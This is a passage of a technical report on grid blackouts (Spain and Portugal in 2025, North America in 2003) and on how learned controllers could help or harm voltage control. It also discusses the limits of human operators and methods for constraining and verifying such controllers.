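Disconnecting customers helps when frequency is falling, but it can worsen a cascade caused by high voltage, because lines that carry less current absorb less reactive power, which raises the voltage further. NERC describes an incident in which about 1,500 MW of demand disconnected on its own after a line fault, and both frequency and voltage rose. A controller trained only to restore frequency could therefore worsen an overvoltage cascade by disconnecting customers.

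### Spain and Portugal on the morning of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published its expert panel's final report on 20 March 2026. The report calls the blackout the most severe on the European system in more than 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The automation the panel describes was conventional, not learned.

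Voltages in Spain began to vary noticeably at 10:30, according to ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Spanish rules allow the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while the Portuguese limit is 420 kV. A relay set to 1.10 pu trips at 440 kV, so the Spanish limit leaves a margin of only 5 kV. Lombardi (2026) reports for Reuters that the panel found the margin very small or non-existent.

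Two oscillations occurred in the half-hour before the blackout. The first began around 12:03, with power and voltage swinging at 0.63 Hz. Albustami and Taha report that the panel traced this oscillation to a converter. The second, around 12:19, was a slower swing of 0.21 Hz between Spain and the rest of the continent. Following a shared protocol, the Spanish and French operators switched on extra lines, reduced Spain's exports to France and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power.

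These measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. A high-voltage line generates reactive power whatever its load, and absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of its current. Suppose a line generates 200 MVAr and absorbs 240. If its current halves, it absorbs only 60 MVAr and becomes a net source of 140. Reducing exports lowers the current in existing lines, and switching on more lines spreads the current and adds new sources of reactive power.

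Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have offset this. Operators had disconnected some of them when voltage dipped during the oscillations, and had to switch each one manually. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

### The last 90 seconds

A minute before the blackout, voltage on the 400 kV network was still below 420 kV, with no notable oscillation, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). The table combines timings from ENTSO-E's briefing and its earlier slides, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), with details from T&D World and Digital Substation.

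| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; net demand on distribution grids rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A generation transformer near Granada trips, and the grid loses 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW of wind and solar power trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
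| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting to France |
| 12:33:29 | Complete blackout |

The renewable plants that reduced output in the first 48 seconds were running at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power was always the same share of their active power:

Q = P tan(arccos pf)

At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for every megawatt it produces. Albustami and Taha therefore calculate that the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 MVAr of absorption while voltage was already rising. Investigators still don't know why some of these plants reduced their output.

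Overvoltage protection disconnected the Granada transformer, which had been carrying 165 MVAr of absorption. The 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV (1.045 pu), well within Spanish limits, but the voltage on the plant's side was probably higher. In Badajoz, the last reading before the trip was 434 kV. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that many renewable plants share collector substations, so one relay can disconnect several plants at once.

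By 12:33:18, Spain had lost about 2,500 MW of generation, including the earlier reductions. The Continental European grid holds reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the loss of active power alone shouldn't have caused a collapse. But voltage had passed 435 kV, and each further trip reduced the absorption of reactive power that was holding voltage down. Many solar systems smaller than 1 MW also tripped, and distribution companies could not see their output in real time.

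At least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable requirements, according to T&D World. Digital Substation reports that some units tripped instantly in response to a voltage measured far from their connection point. The panel couldn't establish why most of the early trips happened.

Conventional plants were supposed to hold the voltage down. Under a Spanish rule from 2000, plants above 30 MW set their own reactive power using a formula based on local voltage. The operator later checks 12 samples an hour against the formula, and a plant passes if at least nine match. The rule doesn't specify how quickly plants must respond, and the whole cascade could fit between two samples. Albustami and Taha report that several plants matched in fewer than 75% of samples that morning, although the panel doesn't conclude that they broke the rules.

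Both countries have defence plans that automatically disconnect pumps and then customers when frequency falls. The plans worked as intended on the transmission grid but couldn't stop an overvoltage cascade. EPRI warns that disconnecting demand sometimes makes overvoltage worse.

### Restoration and recommendations

Spain first imported power from France and Morocco, then started several of its own plants without outside supply (a black start). Portugal began by black-starting two plants and later reconnected to Spain. Restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

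The panel made more than 20 recommendations. The main ones on voltage are that generators, including solar and wind plants, should respond to voltage instead of holding a fixed power factor, and that every country should keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV. The 420 kV limit would widen the margin below a 440 kV relay setting from 5 kV to 20 kV.

The recommendations also call for plant owners to check their protection settings and for small solar systems to ride through high voltage. Others cover faster detection of oscillations, defence plans that account for rapid voltage changes, and black-start tests about every three years. ENTSO-E also found that overvoltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia, according to Balkan Green Energy News, so the risk isn't unique to Spain.

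### Who was responsible

The panel left liability to the national authorities. The Spanish government, the grid operator and the generators emphasise different failures.

The government's report describes a chain reaction of overvoltages and disconnections. Its first contributing factor, quoted in Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*, is that the system had "insufficient dynamic control capabilities" to keep voltage stable. This could mean that too few plants were scheduled to control voltage, or that the scheduled plants did too little.

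Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, emphasises the generators' role more. It recommends making voltage-control providers meet their obligations and reviewing protection settings to prevent further "incorrect" disconnections. It also says load shedding worked correctly on its network.

Generating companies emphasise the operator's planning. Two of Spain's largest, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, which relies on the 2025 factual report and data from the companies. EPRI says it doesn't assign blame, but it notes that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled on 28 April than on any other day in 2025, and that operators made more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. It also questions whether the grid had the minimum number of conventional generators that the operator's development plan called for.

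A plant in Andalusia became unavailable on the evening of 27 April, and another plant replaced it overnight. In the morning, the grid operator concluded that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day, a decision that is central to this dispute.

The final report partly supports each side. Some conventional plants provided less voltage control than the formula required, and some protection settings were wrong. The operator also relied on manually switched reactors. The rules didn't specify how quickly conventional plants had to respond, so a plant could have followed them and still contributed little in the final minute. Lombardi reports that the panel also thought the handling of the links with France might have made matters worse.

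### Where a learned controller could have helped or harmed

ENTSO-E's panel didn't assess learned controllers. The points below are inferences from its timeline and from simulations, not findings of the panel.

**Damping the oscillations, 12:03 to 12:32.** The operators' measures to damp the oscillations used up some of the voltage margin. A learned adviser that scored only damping would have recommended the same measures as the protocol, perhaps sooner, but one that also scored voltage could have recommended reconnecting a reactor for each line switched on. A 0.21 Hz swing lasts almost five seconds, so a controller that reads the voltage at its lowest point might disconnect a reactor that has to be reconnected two or three seconds later.

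**The fall in renewable output, 12:32:00 to 12:32:48.** Output fell by an average of about 10 MW per second. Because the plants ran at a fixed power factor, they absorbed less reactive power as their active power dropped. A voltage controller, learned or conventional, could have used the freed inverter capacity to absorb more. But learned trading software could cause such a drop if many plants responded to the same price.

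**The Granada trip, 12:32:57.** The voltage on the 400 kV side was 1.045 pu, so a learned policy that acts only outside the usual range of 0.95 to 1.05 pu would have done nothing. To prevent the trip, it would have needed the voltage at the relay and the relay's setting. The Jiangsu controller was also limited by updating its settings only every five minutes.

The Iberian cascade paused from 12:32:57 to 12:33:16 before reaching Badajoz, and those 19 seconds are long compared with an inverter's response time. Albustami and colleagues reproduced the cascade's mechanism on a 2,000-bus test grid, though the grid isn't a model of the Spanish network. In one simulation with relays that waited one second before tripping, a 708 MW fall in output tripped 17 of the 26 plants within two seconds. Absorbing another 331 MVAr of reactive power kept all 26 connected.

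A learned controller could try to provide that response, but several of the team's results show how it could fail:

- When relays tripped at a voltage just 0.005 pu lower than assumed, the calculated actions left 402 trips on the 2,000-bus grid.
- One fixed response for every event removed the need to identify the event, but on the same grid it pulled some voltages down to 0.39 pu.
- The smallest sufficient actions had little margin. In all 14 cases tested, absorbing between a tenth and a half less let a plant trip again.
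- Five of 21 actions prevented trips for two seconds but allowed them later.

The third result is a particular concern for reinforcement learning, because a reward that penalises reactive power use favours the smallest action that works in the simulator, which may be too small on the real grid. The last result means that two-second training episodes could reward a policy that only delays the cascade. A policy that reacts too strongly could also start an oscillation.

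The same study tested a simple rule in which each plant absorbed as much reactive power as it could, starting 100 milliseconds after the voltage at its own relay crossed the relay's limit. No plant tripped within 30 seconds on either of the two grids tested, although the voltage at one bus fell to 0.89 pu. Some plants still tripped when the rule waited one second or used the voltage on the transmission side of the transformer. Choosing the right measurement and acting quickly may therefore matter more than using a learned policy, and any learned controller should have to outperform this rule.

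Screening for dangerous situations doesn't require machine learning either. Albustami and Taha's method uses a physical model to calculate which relays the next event could trip. In simulation, it flagged every event that caused a second trip within the relay's time window.

As the grid collapsed after 12:33:19, frequency was falling while voltage was dangerously high. A learned load-shedding policy could have disconnected the customers whose loss would raise voltage least, but only if it had been trained on both problems at once. Even a good choice probably wouldn't have saved the grid so late in the cascade.

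### Incidents attributed to learned controllers

Investigators have not attributed any well-known grid disturbance to a learned controller. The official accounts of Hornsea, Blue Cut, South Australia and the Iberian blackout all describe conventional automation. Smaller disturbances receive much less attention, so a learned controller may have contributed to one without anyone reporting it.

The lack of cases is most likely due to how few learned controllers operate grid equipment in a closed loop. The record is short and covers so little use that it provides almost no evidence of how often such controllers would fail if utilities adopted them widely.

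Missing data could also hide a controller's role. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that the owners of several plants had no fault recordings, so the panel couldn't find out why their units tripped. Clocks at different sites weren't always synchronized closely enough to show which event came first. When hundreds of megawatts trip within a second, that can make it impossible to tell the cause of a voltage rise from its effects.

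Even a good relay record may show only the last step, such as the voltage crossing a limit, and not which controller had stopped absorbing reactive power a second earlier. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2023) advises investigators to find the exact reason for each trip, because a plant's controls may have disconnected it without any relay operating.

European rules also classify an incident by its effects, such as lost generation, lost demand and time outside voltage limits. The classification chapter reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) records that voltage in Spain was above 1.1 pu for 16 seconds. A voltage violation must last more than 30 seconds, so Spain had no official violation before the collapse, even though overvoltage caused the blackout.

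Nothing suggests that learned software ordered the unexplained part of the 500 MW reduction. But if a learned trading policy had ordered it, measurements of power and voltage would look the same as if a person or a fixed rule had. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need accurately timestamped records of the controller's inputs, its commands and the version of the policy in use.

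## What control-room operators can and cannot catch

A human supervisor can stop a failure only if it develops slowly enough and is visible in the information available. Many of the failures described so far are too fast for an operator to stop. In the North American blackout of August 2003, operators had enough time but didn't know for more than an hour that anything was wrong. Despite these limits, utilities and regulators often treat human supervision as the safeguard for learned software, and official guidance on AI in industrial equipment also relies on it.

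### How long a person needs

An operator has to receive the data, notice a problem, work out its cause and act. Suppose the readings are 4 seconds old, noticing takes 20 seconds, diagnosis takes two minutes and sending a command takes 30 seconds. The total is almost three minutes, which would be quick for an unfamiliar fault. The table compares this response time with failures from earlier sections.

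| Failure | Time available | Can an operator stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency falls in a 100 MVA island that is 20 MW short | 0.4 seconds to reach 49 Hz | No |
| An inverter with too high a gain updates once a second | About 4 seconds until voltage is 10% too high | No |
| Overvoltage cascade in Spain and Portugal | 32 seconds from the Granada trip to the blackout | No |
| A transmission line overheats | Usually minutes | Often |
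| A voltage reading freezes while a controller updates every five minutes | About 20 minutes until voltage is too low | Only if another meter shows the true voltage |
| A battery sells energy promised as reserve | Hours | Yes, if the state of charge is correct |

Only automatic safeguards, such as relays and limits on the controller's output, can act in time against the first three. An operator can still reduce the risk beforehand, for example by switching off a learned controller before a storm, or switch the controller off afterwards to prevent a repeat.

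Some fast failures may not appear on the operator's screen. Control rooms typically collect readings every few seconds, and some take minutes. Suppose the earlier inverter, whose voltage alternates between 0.970 and 1.036 pu, updates once a second. If the control room reads the voltage every 4 seconds, every reading falls on the same side of the swing. The screen could show a steady 1.036 pu, which is within limits.

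### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The main account, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), puts the lost demand at 61,800 MW and the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Some areas had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The software involved was conventional rather than learned.

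The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw reliability across a wider region. MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a network model to calculate voltages and power flows. A second program used the results to predict what would happen if another line or power station failed.

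| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a poor result because its model includes a line that is out of service |
| 13:07 | An analyst has corrected the model but forgets to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on |
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit in northern Ohio trips |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and a backup takes over |
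| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | A 345 kV line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms still don't work |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more 345 kV lines touch trees and trip |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the IT staff about the alarms |
| 16:04 | MISO's state estimator is fully back in automatic operation |
| 16:06 | Another 345 kV line, badly overloaded, trips and starts the cascade |

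MISO staff discovered at about 14:40 that the state estimator's automatic runs were off. When they turned the runs back on, the estimator failed again, because another line had tripped at 14:02 and the model still showed it in service. An operator mistakenly confirmed that the line was working, and nobody checked with the neighbouring grid operator until about 15:30.

FirstEnergy's alarms had been out for 88 minutes when the control room reported the problem to the IT staff. The rest of the system was still collecting valid data, so operators could have found the line trips by searching through their displays, but they had no obvious reason to look. Screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds, and the pens on some paper charts kept drawing the last valid value as a flat line. Investigators found no sign that anyone noticed the charts.

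FirstEnergy's control room did receive warnings by telephone. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line that had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. A nuclear plant, MISO and others called later. By about 15:46, when the danger was becoming clear, the only remedy left was to disconnect at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody did so, and it may already have been too late.

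NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and rejects the explanation that "the alarm processor failed". FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, and its planning had left very little spare reactive power. Even so, the cascade did not start until an hour after the first of FirstEnergy's 345 kV lines tripped, and operators with working alarms would have had a much better chance of using that hour to prevent it.

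### Software that fails without an alarm

FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in good condition. The system had no alarm to tell them that the alarm software had stopped. After the restart, IT staff confirmed that the programs were running, but nobody checked with the control room that alarms were coming through. A test alarm sent every minute along the whole path, from the incoming data to the operator's screen, could have exposed the fault within a minute or two.

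The backup server didn't help because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there. A spare copy of a learned controller has a similar weakness, because it would respond to a bad reading the same way as the original.

A learned controller's failure can also be harder to recognise than the state estimator's. MISO's estimator produced an obvious error because it couldn't reconcile its network model with the measurements. An ordinary neural network produces a setting for almost any input, including a frozen voltage reading, and the setting may look normal. To catch such a failure, the utility could compare the voltage change expected after each action with the change on an independent meter. The operator should get an alarm if the controller keeps absorbing reactive power and its own voltage reading doesn't change.

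### Automation bias and loss of practice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the system gave no warning. The operator who dismissed AEP's call made the second error. But it isn't careless for operators to rely on their alarms when they have no reason to think they are broken, so the case is only partly evidence of bias. Controlled studies of automation bias among grid operators are hard to find, and it is unknown how large the effect is with learned controllers.

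A controller can be hard to supervise because it is reliable. The learned voltage controller in Jiangsu failed on only about one grid snapshot in 169, so an operator who approved every setting without reading it would almost always have been right. With a new setting every five minutes, spending two minutes checking each one would take 9.6 hours a day, for a chance to catch about two errors. Few utilities would pay for that much checking, and few operators could stay alert while doing it.

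Operators can also lose manual skills when software does the work. Before the 2025 blackout, Spanish operators did switching by hand. If a learned controller normally did that switching, operators would get little practice, but they would still have to take over when the controller failed, probably in unusual conditions.

The argument that automation erodes operators' skills is plausible, but the 2003 blackout doesn't show whether it is true. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that FirstEnergy's operators lacked the training to recognise and handle emergencies. Simulator drills would help with both problems. Operators could also run the grid with the controller off for a few shifts a month, though voltage control would be somewhat worse during those shifts.

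### Overloaded operators make mistakes too

Operators would still make mistakes without AI in the control room. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from a US national laboratory, describes floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. He argues that operators most need help in emergencies, when they have the most information to sort through and the least time. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, estimate that about 140 primary and backup control centres in the United States process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds.

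Kroposki's laboratory proposes a tool that ranks alarms by priority and by how soon someone must act, then suggests a likely cause and relevant procedures. Its planned assistant, eGridGPT, would combine a language model with grid simulations so that operators could test a remedy before using it.

The 2003 blackout offers some support for this idea. MISO's screens received breaker alarms from FirstEnergy's grid, but operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. They missed the alarms and didn't discover the 15:05 line trip until that evening. A tool that named the line and explained its importance might have changed the outcome. However, ordinary software can match breakers to lines, and MISO hadn't finished connecting it.

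An alarm-ranking tool could also hide important alarms. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 alarms in an hour are important, and the tool hides 2% of them. It would hide an important alarm about once every five hours at that rate. An operator reading the full list might miss far more, so the tool could still be a clear improvement. A fair trial would give operators the same simulated emergencies with and without the tool and include cases in which it was wrong. Kroposki also asks how to validate AI performance, and Choi and colleagues call for rigorous testing and human oversight.

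Argonne National Laboratory is developing an assistant called GridMind, which is unrelated to the voltage controller Grid Mind. Language models coordinate the work, but established engineering tools produce all the numerical results, which should prevent invented numbers. This safeguard wouldn't necessarily reveal that the assistant had run the wrong study or that a measurement was false.

### A training method with a simulated operator

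Another proposal uses an operator's knowledge during training instead of supervision afterwards. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) trains a policy to control capacitor banks and batteries. Before the simulator carries out an action, a power-flow calculation predicts the resulting voltages. If any would fall outside 0.95 to 1.05 pu, a "human-guidance" module changes the action.

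The module first tries switching a capacitor bank. If this isn't enough, it adjusts a battery's reactive power by

ΔQ = ΔV/S

where ΔV is the voltage change needed to get back to the limit and S is how much the voltage rises per unit of reactive power. With a predicted voltage of 1.06 pu and S = 0.2, the battery has to absorb another 0.01/0.2, or 0.05 pu. The module then adjusts active power if necessary.

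HI-LSAC trains the policy on both the rejected action and the corrected one. The rejected action always gets a lower reward, and a second term in the training objective pulls the policy towards the correction. HI-LSAC also raises the penalty for voltage violations while they persist.

Akter and Nazaripouya tested the trained policy on a simulated 13-bus feeder for 50 episodes of 24 steps, with the correction module switched off. The policy had no voltage violations, while the four comparison methods had voltages outside the limits in 0.36% to 2.82% of readings. It also had the lowest power losses. The result is promising, but 50 episodes without a violation are statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 6% of episodes. The largest voltage deviation was 0.0489 pu, only 0.0011 pu inside the limit, so a small sensor error could have caused a violation.

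The study used an algorithm in place of human operators. The algorithm had access to the same simulator as the policy and could test several corrections before choosing one. The study therefore did not test whether real operators would notice unsafe actions, how quickly they would respond or whether their corrections would be as good. It does show that correcting unsafe actions during training can produce a better policy in simulation. A utility could use the method without asking an operator to watch every action after training.

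### RAND's simulations of many operators with AI

Supervision could become harder when many companies on the same grid use AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, simulated this for the research organisation RAND. The "operators" in their model are companies that generate power or buy it for groups of customers. At each step, the model picks one at random to change its output or demand. It chooses action a with probability

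exp(Tu(a)) / Σ exp(Tu(b))

where u is the action's value to the company, the sum covers all the available actions b, and a higher T makes the best action more likely. Bad choices remain possible. If a company has two options and Tu is 5 lower for the harmful one, it chooses that option about 0.7% of the time, or about seven times in 1,000 turns.

Companies with AI could choose from every possible action, while the others could make only small changes. The researchers varied the number of companies with AI from one to twelve of each type and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps. When only a few companies had AI, the grid reached a high level of social welfare, which combines benefits and costs with a penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand. As more companies had AI, more runs fell to a much lower level. A company with AI could make a mistake too large for the next company to offset,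 while companies without AI made only small mistakes.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the model, AI gives companies more options but makes them no less likely to choose badly. The decline didn't appear when the researchers made AI users better at choosing the best action, quicker to act, or less likely to lose communication. Limiting AI users to small changes also prevented the decline, although welfare then settled below the best level. The model doesn't calculate voltage or frequency, and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the published model on which it was based. The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

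A RAND article for general readers says operators without AI struggle to understand unexpected moves by those who use it, and calls for active human oversight. The model doesn't include people trying to understand those moves, so it can't test whether oversight works. Its results more directly support limiting how far an automated system can change its output in one step.

### New York's inquiry into utilities' AI

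In September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies for managing them, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The commission says the extent of AI in the state's utility operations "remains unclear". It is concerned about false outputs, configuration errors, cyberattacks and software that fails outside familiar conditions. It plans to compare the utilities' procedures with accepted standards for managing AI.

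The uses reported so far include predicting outages and electricity demand, finding grid capacity for large customers, analysing drone images of vegetation and improving customer service. None of these is closed-loop control of voltage, batteries or islanding. The order's definition of AI covers systems that make decisions affecting physical equipment, so utilities would have to list a learned controller if they had one. The inquiry has just begun and has no findings yet.

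## Limiting what a learned controller can do

Because operators can't stop the fastest failures, most limits on a learned controller have to work automatically. Engineers can build limits into training, check the finished policy before it is deployed, and place checks between its output and the equipment.

### Limits during training

The simplest way to teach a policy a voltage limit is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every violation. Akter and Nazaripouya point out that a small penalty may leave persistent violations, while a very large one can make the policy too cautious. Constrained RL adjusts the penalty as training goes on. It states the task as

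maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost (for example, the number of voltage violations) and d the cost allowed. The training algorithm combines the two into J_r − λ(J_c − d). The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, works as a price for each violation, and the algorithm updates it repeatedly:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

If the limit is one violation a day, the policy averages three, and η is 0.5, each update raises λ by 1. The penalty keeps rising until the policy meets the limit. This is also a feedback loop, and it can overshoot. A high λ makes the policy overcautious, so violations disappear, λ falls, and the violations return. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) describe such training as unstable in practice.

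A policy can meet a limit on expected violations and still fail badly on one occasion. If the limit is an average of one minute a day outside the voltage range, a policy meets it exactly with 99 days of no violations and one day with 100 minutes of them. Adding up the size of violations has a similar flaw. With an upper voltage limit of 1.05 pu, ten readings of 1.06 pu give the same total as one of 1.15 pu, but only the 1.15 pu reading would trip a relay set to 1.10 pu.

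On Akter and Nazaripouya's 13-bus feeder, adding a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic lowered the share of voltages outside the limits from 0.487% to 0.406% but raised the largest deviation from 0.0576 to 0.0605 pu. Both changes are small, and another training run might reverse them.

Hao and colleagues instead train the policy using a measure of risk based on how soon it will cause a violation. In the simplest version, the risk of a state is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation 10 steps away gives a risk of 0.90 and one 200 steps away gives 0.13, so the risk rises before a violation occurs. If an update that improves the reward would also raise the risk, the algorithm removes the part of the update that raises it. In an emergency-braking problem, the policy stayed within its limits from every tested state and scored on average about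 1% below the best possible. Hao and colleagues didn't test the method on a grid, and their proof assumes exact gradients, which real training can only estimate.

### Proving what a neural network will output

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a chosen range, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. For a voltage policy, the statement might be that the requested change in reactive power never exceeds 0.1 pu for any reading between 0.90 and 1.10 pu. The proof doesn't cover readings outside that range or the grid's response.

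A policy that reads only its local voltage is easy to verify. If it is a network with one input and one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, its output is a function with at most 101 straight pieces, and a program can check the slope of each piece almost instantly. If x (the voltage rise per unit of reactive power) never exceeds 0.3, every slope has to be below 2/0.3, or about 6.7. The policy whose slope jumped from 4 to 40 would fail this check.

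Policies with many inputs are much harder to verify. Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained a voltage controller with four hidden layers of 128 units. This network is small by current standards but has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible combinations. Verification programs can rule out most of them in large groups, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

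Faster methods calculate a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer, without tracking how the units depend on one another. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but these methods give it a range of −1 to 1. They never classify an unsafe neural network as safe, but they often can't confirm that a safe one is safe.

In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) calls for mathematical guarantees for the whole system, including the grid. He directs Safeguarded AI, a roughly £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Under his proposal, engineers would express requirements, such as a minimum voltage, as equations. An AI system would produce a proof that the controller meets them, and a separate program would check the proof before deployment. Operators would then monitor whether the real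 grid still matched the model used in the proof.

Dalrymple's main argument is that tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a grid controller might face. But a proof also depends on its assumptions. A gain of 6.5 passes the check above but causes instability if switching raises x to 0.4. The guarantee therefore depends on the monitoring detecting the change before the controller acts on it. Dalrymple says that significant work remains before anyone can use the method in critical infrastructure, including work on the mathematical languages needed to describe such systems.

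### Working out where the system can go

Reachability analysis calculates every state that the controller and the grid together can reach from a given set of starting states. If none is unsafe, the controller passes.

If the single inverter has a gain of 5 and x is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, each step multiplies the voltage error by a number between −0.5 and 0.5. Customers and clouds can also move the voltage by up to 0.01 pu in each step. If the error starts within 0.05 pu, it must be within 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.035 pu after one step and 0.0275 pu after two. This limit keeps shrinking towards 0.02 pu, so the voltage can't leave the permitted range.

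With a gain of 6.5, the multiplier can be as low as −0.95. The largest possible error after one step is 0.0575 pu, which is outside the range, and it then grows towards 0.2 pu. The same controller passed the stability check because stability only ensures that the effect of a single disturbance dies away. Reachability analysis also covers disturbances that keep arriving.

It can also identify states that are safe now but lead to trouble later. In *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning*, Hashima, Hoshino and colleagues simulated a four-bus grid that loses one circuit of its main supply line after 10 seconds. A tap changer gradually restores the customers' voltage, which makes the local generator supply more reactive power. The generator reaches its limit at about 90 seconds, and the voltage collapses at about 300 seconds. A one-step-ahead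 check would not have detected the problem for several minutes.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into 100 values gives 10,000 combinations for two variables and 10 billion for five, the number in Hashima and colleagues' learned model. They avoided this by training a neural network to estimate the probability of collapse, which took about 15,000 simulated episodes and a few hours. Their estimates contained false peaks, which they attribute to approximation error. A learned estimate is useful for finding dangerous conditions but doesn't prove safety.

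### Conformal screening

When a proof is impractical, a statistical method called conformal prediction can limit how often a screening tool misses a dangerous case. It calibrates the tool on past cases. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) applies the method to safety warnings.

A simulator can predict how far the voltage will stay from its limit, and a tool can warn when this predicted margin is too small. To set the threshold, the utility collects 99 cases that turned out to be unsafe and sorts them from smallest to largest predicted margin. If the tool warns whenever the predicted margin is no larger than the 95th value on the list, it will miss at most 5% of new unsafe cases on average, even if the simulator is inaccurate.

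An inaccurate simulator causes false warnings instead. If the 95th value is 0.012 pu, and 8% of safe cases have a predicted margin that small, a controller that updates every five minutes would trigger about 23 false warnings a day. A useless simulator could still meet the 5% limit if the tool gave a warning almost every time, so anyone assessing a screening tool needs both error rates.

The method also needs unsafe cases, at least 19 for a 5% limit and at least 999 for a 0.1% limit. Few utilities have that many real ones, so most of the cases would have to come from a simulator.

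The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, but a learned controller can break this assumption even when it works as intended. If the old controller kept voltages near 1.00 pu and the new one runs them near 1.04 to reduce losses, far more cases fall close to the limit, where a small prediction error matters. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studied the related task of predicting which single equipment failures would overload a line. When conditions changed after deployment, a fixed screening rule could skip failures that did cause overloads. The study replaces the rule with a certificate backed by audits. A utility could run a basic audit by doing the full calculation on a random sample of the skipped cases.

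*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a robust version that allows for a difference between the simulator and the real system. If that difference can change the probability of any outcome by at most 3 percentage points, calibrating for a 2% miss rate keeps the real rate below 5%. This raises the minimum number of unsafe cases from 19 to 49. The utility still has to justify the 3-point limit, and it has little evidence for it before deployment.

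*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a related formula for the confidence that N randomly chosen runs provide, counting whole simulated runs. If 3,000 runs are all safe, there is 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of future runs will be too. For a controller that starts a new run every five minutes, a 99.9% safety rate still allows a failure about every three and a half days.

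### Safety filters

Once the controller is running, a safety filter checks each action before it reaches the equipment. It solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖q − q_π‖² subject to 0.95 ≤ v + X(q − q₀) ≤ 1.05 and −q_max ≤ q ≤ q_max

Here q_π is the reactive power that the policy proposes, q₀ is the present reactive power, v is the present voltage and q_max is the inverter's capacity. X is the table of sensitivities from the linear feeder model. If the model predicts that the proposed action is safe, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter chooses the nearest action that the model predicts is safe.

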